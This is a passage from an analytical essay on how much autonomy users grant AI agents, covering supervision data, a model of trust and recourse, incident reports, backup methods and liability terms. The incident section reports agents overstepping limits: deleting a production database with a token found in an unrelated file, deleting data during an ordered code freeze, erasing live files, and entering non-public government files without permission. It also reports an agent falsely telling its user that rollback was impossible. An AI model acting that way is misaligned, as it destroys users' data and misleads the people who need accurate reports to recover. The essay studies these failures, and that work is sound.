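For privacy reasons, Claude read the records and labeled how complex each task was, whether a person was involved and whether the action could be undone. Anthropic's checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The figure of 73% of calls that appear to have a human in the loop is therefore an upper bound.

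Claude also scored actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, meaning the harm that would follow if the action went wrong. The trust model predicts that users will grant little autonomy where potential harm is high and recourse is poor. Groups of actions that scored high on both risk and autonomy were rare, but few actions of any kind scored high on risk, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest were security tests. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, which fits the prediction. Automated cryptocurrency trading scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. The risk score is surprisingly low for an action that spends money, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

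### How supervision changes with experience

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. The model predicts this increase if people learn from a track record, and a gradual increase makes sense if some users need more evidence than others.

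Other explanations fit too. Some users may have wanted auto-approval from the start but taken a while to change the setting. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusually willing to delegate from the beginning, and people the agent disappointed had probably stopped using it. The comparison doesn't show how much any one person changed.

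Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic infers that experienced users supervise differently, watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but not every interruption is supervision. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had already received enough help.

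Watching also protects a user less than approving does. The translator can stop a payment that needs her approval before it leaves her account, but if she only watches, she may see it too late. Watching therefore works best where she can undo what the agent has just done.

Claude also stopped to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. But an agent can ask only about problems it recognizes. The translator's agent would not have asked about the forged invoice, because it thought the invoice was real.

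Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By contrast, almost all Claude Code turns lasted less than 45 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, since METR's measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works. Also, under Coleman's condition, a 50% success rate justifies relying on an agent only if the potential loss is smaller than the potential gain, so users who decline to hand over five-hour tasks may be judging correctly.

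Better evidence comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fits the model, in which greater reliability makes monitoring less worthwhile.

### Less supervision for harder tasks

In the API data, Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This finding is harder to explain. A complex task can go wrong in more ways and often has more at stake, so one would expect people to supervise it more closely.

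Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. This is plausible, but having more steps doesn't by itself make checking each one less worthwhile. Suppose checking a step takes ten cents' worth of time and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs $500 that can't be recovered. Checking is worthwhile if a step has more than a 0.025% chance of causing an error, whether the task has five steps or 500. The 500-step task costs $50 to check instead of 50 cents, but if each step is equally risky, checking also prevents a hundred times as much expected loss.

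The explanation works better with some further assumptions. A single command in the middle of a long task may be hard to judge without knowing the rest, so checking it takes longer and catches fewer mistakes. The user's attention may also fade. She may have an easier way to check, such as testing the finished program, which takes about as long no matter how many steps the agent took. Testing at the end doesn't help, though, with an email the agent has already sent.

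Anthropic also suggests that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users, who supervise less. It could not test this because it can't measure users' experience on the API. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, offers some support. An instruction from a user whom Claude rated an expert at the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Much of that gap seems to reflect the kind of work experts do. After controlling for the type and value of the task, among other things, the study found that each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% to the number of actions, or about 41% in all. The rating also measures knowledge of the subject, so an "expert" may be new to the agent.

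Another possibility, based on the model, is that complex tasks often put less at risk. A programmer can have an agent write a compiler in a separate copy of a project and throw the copy away if the compiler fails, whereas changing one line of a live website can take the site down. Anthropic reports the share of irreversible actions only for all calls combined, so its figures do not show whether people withdrew supervision mainly where they could undo the result. If they did, the finding would support the model.

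### Four irreversible actions in a run of 500

Only 0.8% of the API calls appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. That rate is reassuringly low for a single action, but irreversible actions add up over a long run. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take 4 irreversible ones on average. If they occurred at random, 98% of such runs would include at least one.

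Most runs are shorter. In the June study, a typical Claude Code session had about four instructions, each of which set off around ten actions. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible, a session of forty actions would include at least one about 27% of the time. This is only an illustration, since the 0.8% comes from the API, not Claude Code.

Irreversible actions are also unlikely to be spread evenly across agents. An agent editing code might take 500 actions without an irreversible one, while an agent answering customers might take an irreversible action every few minutes. Almost half of the sampled calls were for software engineering, and sampling by call gives extra weight to long series of file edits. So the share of businesses whose agents sometimes do something irreversible could be far higher than 0.8%.

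Most irreversible actions, such as sending an email, do no harm. Suppose a run of 500 actions includes four irreversible ones, 0.5% of irreversible actions go wrong, and each mistake costs $2,000. The expected loss is $40 per run. If the user spends a dollar's worth of time checking each of the four and catches 80% of the mistakes, she prevents $32 of expected loss for $4. She needs to approve only four actions instead of 500, provided the software can identify the four irreversible actions. She can reverse mistakes in the other 496, but only if she notices them.

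### Is approval a considered choice?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97% of the commands are safe and useful, someone who reads every prompt carefully will approve 97% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they do object to some things. But a plan invites suggestions about how to do the work, so people may reject one that is safe.

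A better test is whether people refuse when they should. Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% blocked it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than ordinary users would. If the translator caught failures at that rate, approving each batch of invoices would prevent about $5 of expected loss instead of the $32 in the earlier example. So a user who turns off prompts she has stopped reading gives up little protection.

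Many users turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin in a mode that bypasses the prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic published these figures when it announced that an automated check would replace most prompts by default, so it had a reason to emphasize the weaknesses of human approval. The new default, which began in August for most individual and team plans, makes later records harder to interpret because users may not have chosen to turn off the prompts in sessions that lack them.

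A user can even change a setting without meaning to. In 2026, a user of the coding tool Cursor complained on its support forum that his permission setting kept changing (*Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*). According to the reply, the prompt for approving a command included a box, ticked by default, that switched on automatic review, so each time he clicked "Run" without unticking it, he also changed the setting for later commands.

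### Records from other companies

OpenAI's data show people giving agents larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. That share reached 25.6% of a sample by May, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. These figures don't measure how closely people check the results.

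Users who run several agents at once can't watch each one continuously, even if they mean to interrupt when something goes wrong. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users had three or more agents working at the same time at some point each week. Among Cursor's most active users, 86.6% started a new chat while another agent was still running, compared with 25.2% of users in the middle band.

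Hyrax (2026), a company that sells automated code checking, writes in its discussion of a Cursor report that 36.3% of agents' changes bypass manual review. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, uses Cursor's data to show that the share of developers who let agents *commit* changes (save them to a project's history) without a manual step rose from 10% to about 40% in a month. He connects the jump with the release of two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, whereas Anthropic had found that its longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases.

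A developer can review a change after committing it and reverse it if necessary, so Gergely goes too far in taking the figure to mean that these developers no longer check the code themselves. The model would predict that people drop approval at this stage.

Merging a change into a shared project is more consequential. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written changes merged into established public projects in May and June 2026, and found no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. People had reviewed 87.5% of the changes from Cursor but only 33.3% of those from Claude Code, though these two percentages are unreliable because the sample included so few changes from each agent.

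Outsiders can't inspect most of these companies' data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann et al., 2026) is a public alternative, with more than 229,000 user instructions and two million tool calls. It covers open-source developers who agreed to have their sessions recorded. They are probably less worried about leaks than most users, because their code is already public.

### What people say about delegating

To find out why people supervise some actions and not others, researchers have to ask them. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated the agent on five-point scales. Three of the tasks were:

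| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check that nothing is missing | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |

The researchers considered the assignment the highest-stakes task, but the students wanted much more control over the email. Under the model, this is because the agent only identified the assignment file, which a student could check before submitting anything, while nobody could take back the email once it was sent. Reading the email first would also have taken less than a minute.

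Pochampally and colleagues do not attribute the whole difference to irreversibility, because the email also reached another person and involved a different kind of action. The agent also did worst on the email, which may account for some of the lost trust. The students used invented documents and a test email account, so they had little to lose.

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, although most thought the email was adequate or good. The researchers call it *delegation regret* when a user is unhappy that the agent acted without authorization even though it did the job well. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it.

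Some of this regret fits the model, because a bet can be bad even if it turns out well. An agent that sends a good email without the user checking it might send a bad one next time. But part of the complaint seems to be about who has the final say, which resembles the reluctance to give up control in the delegation experiments.

Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder. They could easily delete the file, but only if they knew it was there. When asked afterwards which safeguards they wanted, 15 of the 20 students chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts.

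These preferences don't necessarily conflict with the behavior of Claude Code users, who approve 97% of prompts. The students wanted to approve one email, while Claude Code users face dozens or hundreds of prompts, mostly about routine commands. Both groups might be happy with an agent that asked rarely and only about actions they couldn't undo.

Surveys of developers also need careful interpretation. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 410 developers in which even daily users accepted few of an AI's suggestions at first. But a developer may reject a suggestion only because they wanted different code, which is different from refusing to let an agent act. The paper's own framework is conceptual, but it comes close to treating trust as reliance without recourse. In the framework, a failure's impact depends partly on how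 easily people can detect it and recover from it, and that impact carries more weight when an agent can commit a change without review.

Interviews suggest that the gain from using AI can matter more to users than its reliability. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025. One of them, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to do it herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much in other parts of her life. Another participant, misled by an invented figure in investment advice, said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

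Beacock and colleagues conclude that theories of trust don't adequately explain this behaviour. That may be true of theories that focus on reliability, but Coleman's condition also includes the gain, and a large enough gain can justify relying on something that often fails. Rhonda also recovered most of her loss by making the presentation herself. But the study recruited people who were still using chatbots every day, so it could not show how many others had given up after a similar failure. Users also mostly act on a chatbot's answers themselves, so they may be less forgiving of an agent that sends a bad presentation straight to the investors.

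Neither records nor interviews alone can establish why people grant an agent autonomy. Two programmers may both turn off approval prompts, one because she works in a disposable copy of the code and the other because she is tired of clicking, and their records will look the same. Interviewers can ask for their reasons, but people don't always know why they formed a habit, and they may give the reason that sounds most responsible.

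The biggest gap in the evidence is about compensation. The students' questionnaire covered approval and previews but not who would pay if something went wrong, and the usage studies measured reversibility but not refunds, insurance or liability. These sources provide some evidence that people grant more autonomy when they can undo an action, but none that they do so when someone else will cover the loss. An operator could test whether compensation matters by offering a refund guarantee to a random half of its customers and comparing how often each half turned off approval for payments.

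## Incidents in which an agent's action was hard or impossible to undo

Usage records show how often people leave agents to work alone, but the evidence about what happens when an agent does serious damage comes mostly from incident reports. In several of the best-known cases, users were wrong about what they could undo.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live production database that PocketOS's customers depended on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

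The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where PocketOS tests changes before its customers see them. It tried to fix a mismatch in its login credentials by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed a token to do this, which works like a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

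The deletion also erased Crane's recent backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Railway's documentation listed this as a caveat, but Crane had missed it. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

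Railway recovered the data, though many reports had called it lost. In Railway's post on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer is "back up with all their data". Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The claim that nothing was missing is Railway's, but Crane had been attacking the company in public and had good reason to complain if any data was missing. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He does not say which copy Railway restored.

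Some published accounts of the incident still leave out the recovery. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) counts views of Crane's post up to 28 April, a day after he announced that the data had been recovered, but does not mention the recovery. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary in an international register of AI incidents, records "significant data loss". A count of permanent losses based on such entries would wrongly include this incident.

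The recovery came too late to help the rental companies on Saturday. It also made some of Crane's reconstruction work unnecessary, which he could have avoided had he known what recourse he had. He had overestimated his recovery share *r* before the deletion, because he was counting on backups stored beside the original, and he underestimated it afterwards.

### Better recourse with the same agent

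Railway gave users who deleted a volume through its dashboard 48 hours to undo the deletion. But the agent had sent its command through the API, the channel that programs use, where deletion was immediate. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API.

This change left the agent as likely to delete the wrong volume as before. In the model's notation, it raised *r* and left *p* unchanged. A user can reasonably grant more autonomy after such a change, even though the agent is no better. The window also covers mistakes by people and ordinary scripts.

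In May 2026, a Railway customer asked for help on the company's forum after accidentally replacing a database volume (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). The reply explained that customers have to switch on backups themselves, and that the 48-hour recovery window covers deleted volumes but not wiped ones. An agent that emptied a volume instead of deleting it could therefore still do lasting damage.

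Restricting the token would have affected *p* instead. Crane complains that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project, but concedes that Railway's interface did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job needed. Both agree that Crane granted the agent far more power than he meant to.

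### What users thought they could undo

Two other widely reported cases involve the same kind of mistake about recourse.

| Case | What the user granted | Recourse the user expected | Recourse that existed | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A staging task and, unknowingly, the power to delete production data | Recent backups | A three-month-old copy at once, and recovery by the host about three days later | PocketOS, the rental companies and their customers |
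| Replit, July 2025 | Work on an app, with orders to change nothing during a freeze | None, once the agent had reported that rollback was impossible | A working rollback | The user, who lost about 100 hours of work and was promised compensation |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Repairs to copies of files, on a computer that also held the originals | Untouched originals and, presumably, the project's local history | No remote copy, and no confirmed recovery | The developer |

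Replit sells a service that builds apps from a user's instructions. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying it when its agent deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent acted during a "code and action freeze". The freeze evidently did not block changes, so it protected Lemkin only as far as the agent obeyed it.

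The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would be impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back, according to *Remediation*, an essay by the engineer Vanlightly on repairing the damage that agents do. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already covered rollbacks, including changes to the database. A user who took the agent at its word would have given up on data that he could restore. The discussion of AI-run remedies considers whether an agent's account of its own error deserves any weight.

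Replit's response went further than Railway's. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a single database had served previews, testing and live use. Replit separated the development database from the live one and, as Lemkin's site SaaStr describes, restricted the agent to the development side by default. Its chief executive also announced better rollback and offered Lemkin a refund, SFist (2025) reports. The separation makes a live deletion less likely and better rollback makes it less damaging, so Replit addressed both *p* and *r*.

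The Claude Code case is less certain, because it rests on one Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* calls the deletion alleged. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* has the fullest account, in which a developer gave Claude Code 11 repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data and told it to work only on copies. Ten jobs went well. In the last, the agent had to clear out and rebuild a test folder containing 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the live files. The agent followed them and deleted about 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 48,218 were live.

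The developer was using Git, which stores earlier versions of a project, but the agent had destroyed that history too. Git could still list thousands of filenames but could not recover the files' contents. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) rightly concludes that a history kept on the same computer as the files is no substitute for an independent backup. Claude Code has its own undo feature, but Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation, it covers changes the agent makes with its editing tools but not files it deletes by running a command.

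Crane's agent and the Claude Code agent both seem to have mistaken something valuable for something disposable. Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, describes a similar case from November 2025, in which Claude Code tried to remove a folder it had created by mistake. The folder's name was also the standard abbreviation for the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who gave a related explanation for some deletions by GPT-5.6, saying the model was trying to set up a temporary directory and deleted the user's home directory by mistake.

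Requiring an agent to ask before irreversible actions does not help when the agent mistakes another folder for a temporary one, because deleting a temporary folder would be harmless and it would see no reason to ask. A separate program that checks where a command will take effect could catch the error, and a backup that the agent cannot delete could be used to restore the files.

### How common are these failures?

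Incident reports cannot establish how often such deletions happen, because nobody knows how many similar tasks ended without trouble. Sottiaux referred to "a handful of reports". Ten reported deletions in 100,000 comparable tasks would be a rate of one in 10,000, which ought to worry anyone with a valuable database, but the same ten in ten million tasks would be a rate of one in a million.

The number of incidents is uncertain but probably higher than press coverage suggests. Someone who restores a folder from last night's backup has little reason to post about it, and a company that loses its clients' files has an incentive to keep quiet. The cases that become famous tend to have striking details, such as damage done in nine seconds or an agent's apology, and are probably worse than the typical failure.

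The person reporting an incident can also be sincerely mistaken. In May 2026, a Railway customer wrote in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) that the host's own AI agent had erased a database with no backup. The screenshots showed that the agent had only proposed removing the volume and creating a new one. Nobody had applied the changes, and the data was untouched. If the customer had posted on X and never returned to the forum, the incident might well have been recorded as another catastrophe.

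These cases are therefore better evidence of how recourse fails than of how often agents fail. The PocketOS case alone shows that a backup stored with the original can be lost with it.

### Ways of undoing an agent's work

Engineers have four main methods of making an agent's actions reversible.

*Soft deletion* hides data and erases it only after a waiting period, as with Railway's 48-hour window or the Trash on a personal computer. It protects data only when the delete command uses it. In *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, a user of Cursor's forum reports that the missing files were not in the Trash, so anyone relying on the Trash to undo an agent's mistakes would have been as shocked as Crane was.

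The user also has to notice in time. Suppose an agent deletes a volume at five o'clock on a Friday afternoon, and the business is closed for the weekend. The 48 hours run out on Sunday, and the owner finds out on Monday. More generally, if the time it takes to notice follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* hours, the chance of noticing within the window is

1 − e^(−48/*m*).

That is 86% if people take a day on average to notice, but only 25% if they take a week. A window that is long enough for a busy production database may be too short for an archive that somebody opens twice a year.

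*Isolated backups* are copies that survive whatever happens to the original. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a service that keeps the copies in a separate vault, so a customer who loses a volume can restore them to a new one. The first backup copies everything and later ones copy only what has changed, which makes frequent backups cheaper. Permissions have to be isolated too, since a separate vault is little help if the agent finds a token that can delete both the original and its backups.

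A backup restores data only to the point when the copy was made. With daily backups, a failure at a random moment destroys half a day's work on average. Crane would have lost three months of work by restoring his fallback copy. Slow corruption is harder to repair than a sudden deletion because the newer backups contain it too. According to its August 2026 guide, Railway offers daily backups kept for six days, weekly backups kept for a month and monthly backups kept for three months. If an agent introduced errors into customers' records and nobody noticed for four months, every remaining scheduled backup would contain the errors. Railway also warns that wiping a volume still deletes these backups, and recommends exporting the database separately as protection.

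*Versioning* keeps earlier states of a file or a whole system so a user can go back to the last good one. Git and Replit's rollback both work this way. Replit's rollback discards every change after the chosen point, including the user's own edits. If an agent makes a mistake on Monday and the user finds it on Friday, she may have to give up four days of good work or repair the mistake by hand. The stored versions also need protection from the agent, as the developer with 48,218 missing files discovered.

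*Delayed execution* holds an action before it takes effect. Railway's dashboard collects proposed changes and applies them only when the user deploys, which is why danniel-porto's database survived. Strictly speaking, this is monitoring rather than recourse. A user who approves everything by habit would have applied the change that frightened danniel-porto.

Unlike the other methods, delay can stop an action whose effects would spread beyond the user's own systems. Backups would not have helped with the translator's leaked contract, but if her agent had held each email for an hour, she would have had time to spot the wrong attachment. She would have to check her outbox during that hour, and her clients would wait longer for replies. An hour's delay matters little for most correspondence but could be serious in an emergency or a fast-moving market.

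### After a disclosure

Once information has left a system, people can only limit its use. Railway faced this problem after an outside attacker broke into its systems in October 2026, and would have faced the same problem if a customer's agent had leaked the data. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) write in *Incident Report* that the attacker obtained and decrypted stored settings from at most 1.85% of customers' workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway's engineers noticed the attacker six and a half hours after the first break-in.

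Such settings often include the keys that let one program use another. Railway urged all its users to replace theirs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Railway Says Hackers May Have Decrypted Customer Secrets* (2026). The 48-hour window and the offsite backups didn't help with this, because the customers still had their keys but someone else might have them too.

Replacing a key makes the stolen copy useless, but it cannot reverse anything the thief has already done with it. A leaked key is still easier to deal with than a leaked contract, because the owner cannot change what the contract revealed. When the translator decides which files her agent may open, she should therefore treat passwords she can replace as less dangerous than secrets she can't, provided she would find out about a leak quickly.

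### When the victim does not know

Crane found out about the deletion almost at once and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. People notice when a database disappears, but a file looks the same after someone has read or copied it, so the victim may depend on whoever caused the harm to report it.

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending went without permission into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was the agent's developer, operator and user. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, was a third party.

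Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the event. OpenAI may not have known about the incident for up to 54 of those days, but it knew for at least the last 29, while Services Australia did not.

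OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness in its portal on 15 September, and word reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Coker (2026) reported the government's disclosure on 24 September in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

The harm appears to have been small. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that, according to officials, the portal held aggregated statistics and not patients' records. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had accessed personal information or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. He had good reason to, because the delay would have mattered a great deal if the files had been more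 sensitive. Services Australia could not repair the weakness until it knew about it, and anyone else who found it in the meantime could have used it.

The recovery share in the model therefore needs another factor. Let *d* be the chance that someone able to act learns of the harm in time, and *s* the share of the loss that they can then restore. If nothing can be restored without that knowledge, then

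*r* = *d* × *s*.

When an agent accidentally deletes a live database, *d* is close to one and *r* depends on the quality of the backups. When an agent discloses data to strangers, *d* may be close to zero, and then even a generous promise of compensation is worth little. A third party can do less than a user to raise *d*, because he may not know that an agent has handled his data.

An agent's operator can raise *d* by keeping a record of what the agent does, searching that record promptly and telling the people affected. The victim's own records help only if they last long enough. An agency in Services Australia's position that kept access logs for only 60 days would have erased the entries for 19 June more than three weeks before OpenAI's email arrived.

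## Liability, contracts and insurance as recourse

A user who discovers a loss in time still needs someone to cover it. After the translator's agent pays $2,000 on a forged invoice, she can turn to the company that supplied the agent, a court, her bank or an insurer. The help she can expect from each depends largely on contracts, laws and policies in place before the loss, and several of them offer her very little.

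### What the terms of service offer

Suppose she subscribes to an agent directly from its developer, so that one firm is both developer and operator. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, she gets the service "as is", with no warranty that it will be accurate or keep her data safe. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover agents more directly, making the user responsible for all "Actions" Claude takes on her behalf, such as operating software. Anthropic also warns her not to rely on an Action without independently confirming its accuracy. But she hasn't delegated much if she has to confirm every payment before it goes out, and the forger may already have emptied the account if she confirms it afterwards.

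Both companies cap what they will pay. OpenAI's cap is $100 or the fees she paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's works the same way but counts only six months of fees. Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer*, part of a survey of consumer terms from April 2026, gives Google's cap as the greater of $200 and 12 months' fees. If she has subscribed for at least a year and loses $2,000, these are the highest recovery shares (*r*) that the caps allow:

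| Subscription | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| $20 a month | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| $200 a month | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

On the $20 plan, an *r* of 0.12 barely lowers the reliability she needs before leaving the agent alone, from 97.6% to 97.2%. The $200 plan looks much better, but OpenAI or Google would only be returning part of the $2,400 she had paid over the year.

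These figures are also upper limits. To collect anything, she has to show that the company is liable, which "as is" terms make difficult. OpenAI excludes indirect and consequential losses, and could argue that money sent to a forger counts as such a loss. Anthropic excludes direct losses too, so its cap matters only where that exclusion fails. Consumer law in some places overrides such clauses, as both companies acknowledge.

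Claiming also costs money and time. If she has a probability *w* of winning an award *A* and spends *c* on the claim, then

*r* = (*w* × *A* − *c*) / *L*.

If she has a 50% chance of recovering $240 and the claim costs her $100, it is worth $20 on average, or 1% of her loss. If the claim would cost her more than $120, she should drop it, and *r* is zero.

OpenAI requires most customers to use *arbitration*, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. A customer must first spend up to 60 days trying to settle. She can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening her account. Either way, she can take an individual claim to a small claims court, which is probably her best route for $2,000. OpenAI also bars class actions, in which many customers sue together. Anthropic's consumer terms have no arbitration clause, but they require customers to sue in San Francisco.

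The caps protect a company best when many customers lose money at once. In the earlier example of five million customers who each lose $2,000, a cap of $240 would limit the company's bill to $1.2 billion. The company might well survive, but only because its customers would bear the other $8.8 billion, in effect insuring it.

The terms can also require an *indemnity*, a promise by the user to cover the company's losses. Anthropic's consumer terms require one from every user for claims arising from their use of the service or its Actions, while OpenAI requires one only from businesses and organizations. If the client whose contract leaked sued Anthropic for $100,000, Anthropic could ask the translator to pay the damages and its legal fees. The indemnity has no cap, although Anthropic's liability to her would be limited to $120 on the $20 plan.

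Loyal Agents found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all put most of the risk on consumers, and that none accepted a defined duty of loyalty or care. OpenAI and xAI also state in their business terms that the company and its customer are not each other's agents. In law, an agent such as a broker owes loyalty to the person she acts for, so companies that sell "agents" have good reason to deny the legal relationship. A separate operator can still promise its customers more than the developer promised the operator, and the refund guarantee in the earlier examples would have to come from such a promise.

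### Product liability in the European Union

Contracts bind only the people who agree to them, and legislatures can override them. For some kinds of harm, Article 15 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) bars the manufacturer of a defective product from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. The Directive counts software as a product, including software used over the internet, and holds developers of AI systems strictly liable as manufacturers.

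The Directive covers only injuries to people, including medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Its effect on the cases in the earlier sections is therefore limited:

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The $2,000 paid to a forger | No | Purely financial loss |
| The leaked contract | No | Data leaks fall under other laws |
| PocketOS's deleted database | No | A company's data, used for business |
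| Family photographs deleted with no backup | Yes | Private data |
| Files used for both work and family life | No | Any professional use excludes data |
| A laptop used for both, ruined by an agent | Yes | Only purely professional property is excluded |

Even if the answer is yes, the victim can claim only if the product was defective. She could recover the cost of restoring the photographs, but whether she could also claim for their sentimental value depends on national law. If she had a free backup, she might have no financial loss to claim. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* contrasts a language model's bad career tip, which the new rules don't cover, with an AI-driven car hitting someone, which they cover if a defect caused the crash. The Directive will therefore matter more as agents control more physical equipment.

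Suppose someone asks an agent to clear a temporary folder and it deletes her photographs instead. To claim compensation, she has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a warning in the terms of service is not enough to make an unsafe product safe. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows an obvious malfunction, for which the European Parliament and Council give the example of an exploding bottle. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her loss, is likely, without explaining how the model works.

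The developer could argue that she was partly at fault, perhaps because she had turned off the approval prompts. It could also use the *development risk* defence by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. This defence is in tension with the recital (explanatory note) that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The defence should be weak by now for deleted folders, because the press has reported such cases since 2025, so a new kind of failure would be a better test of it.

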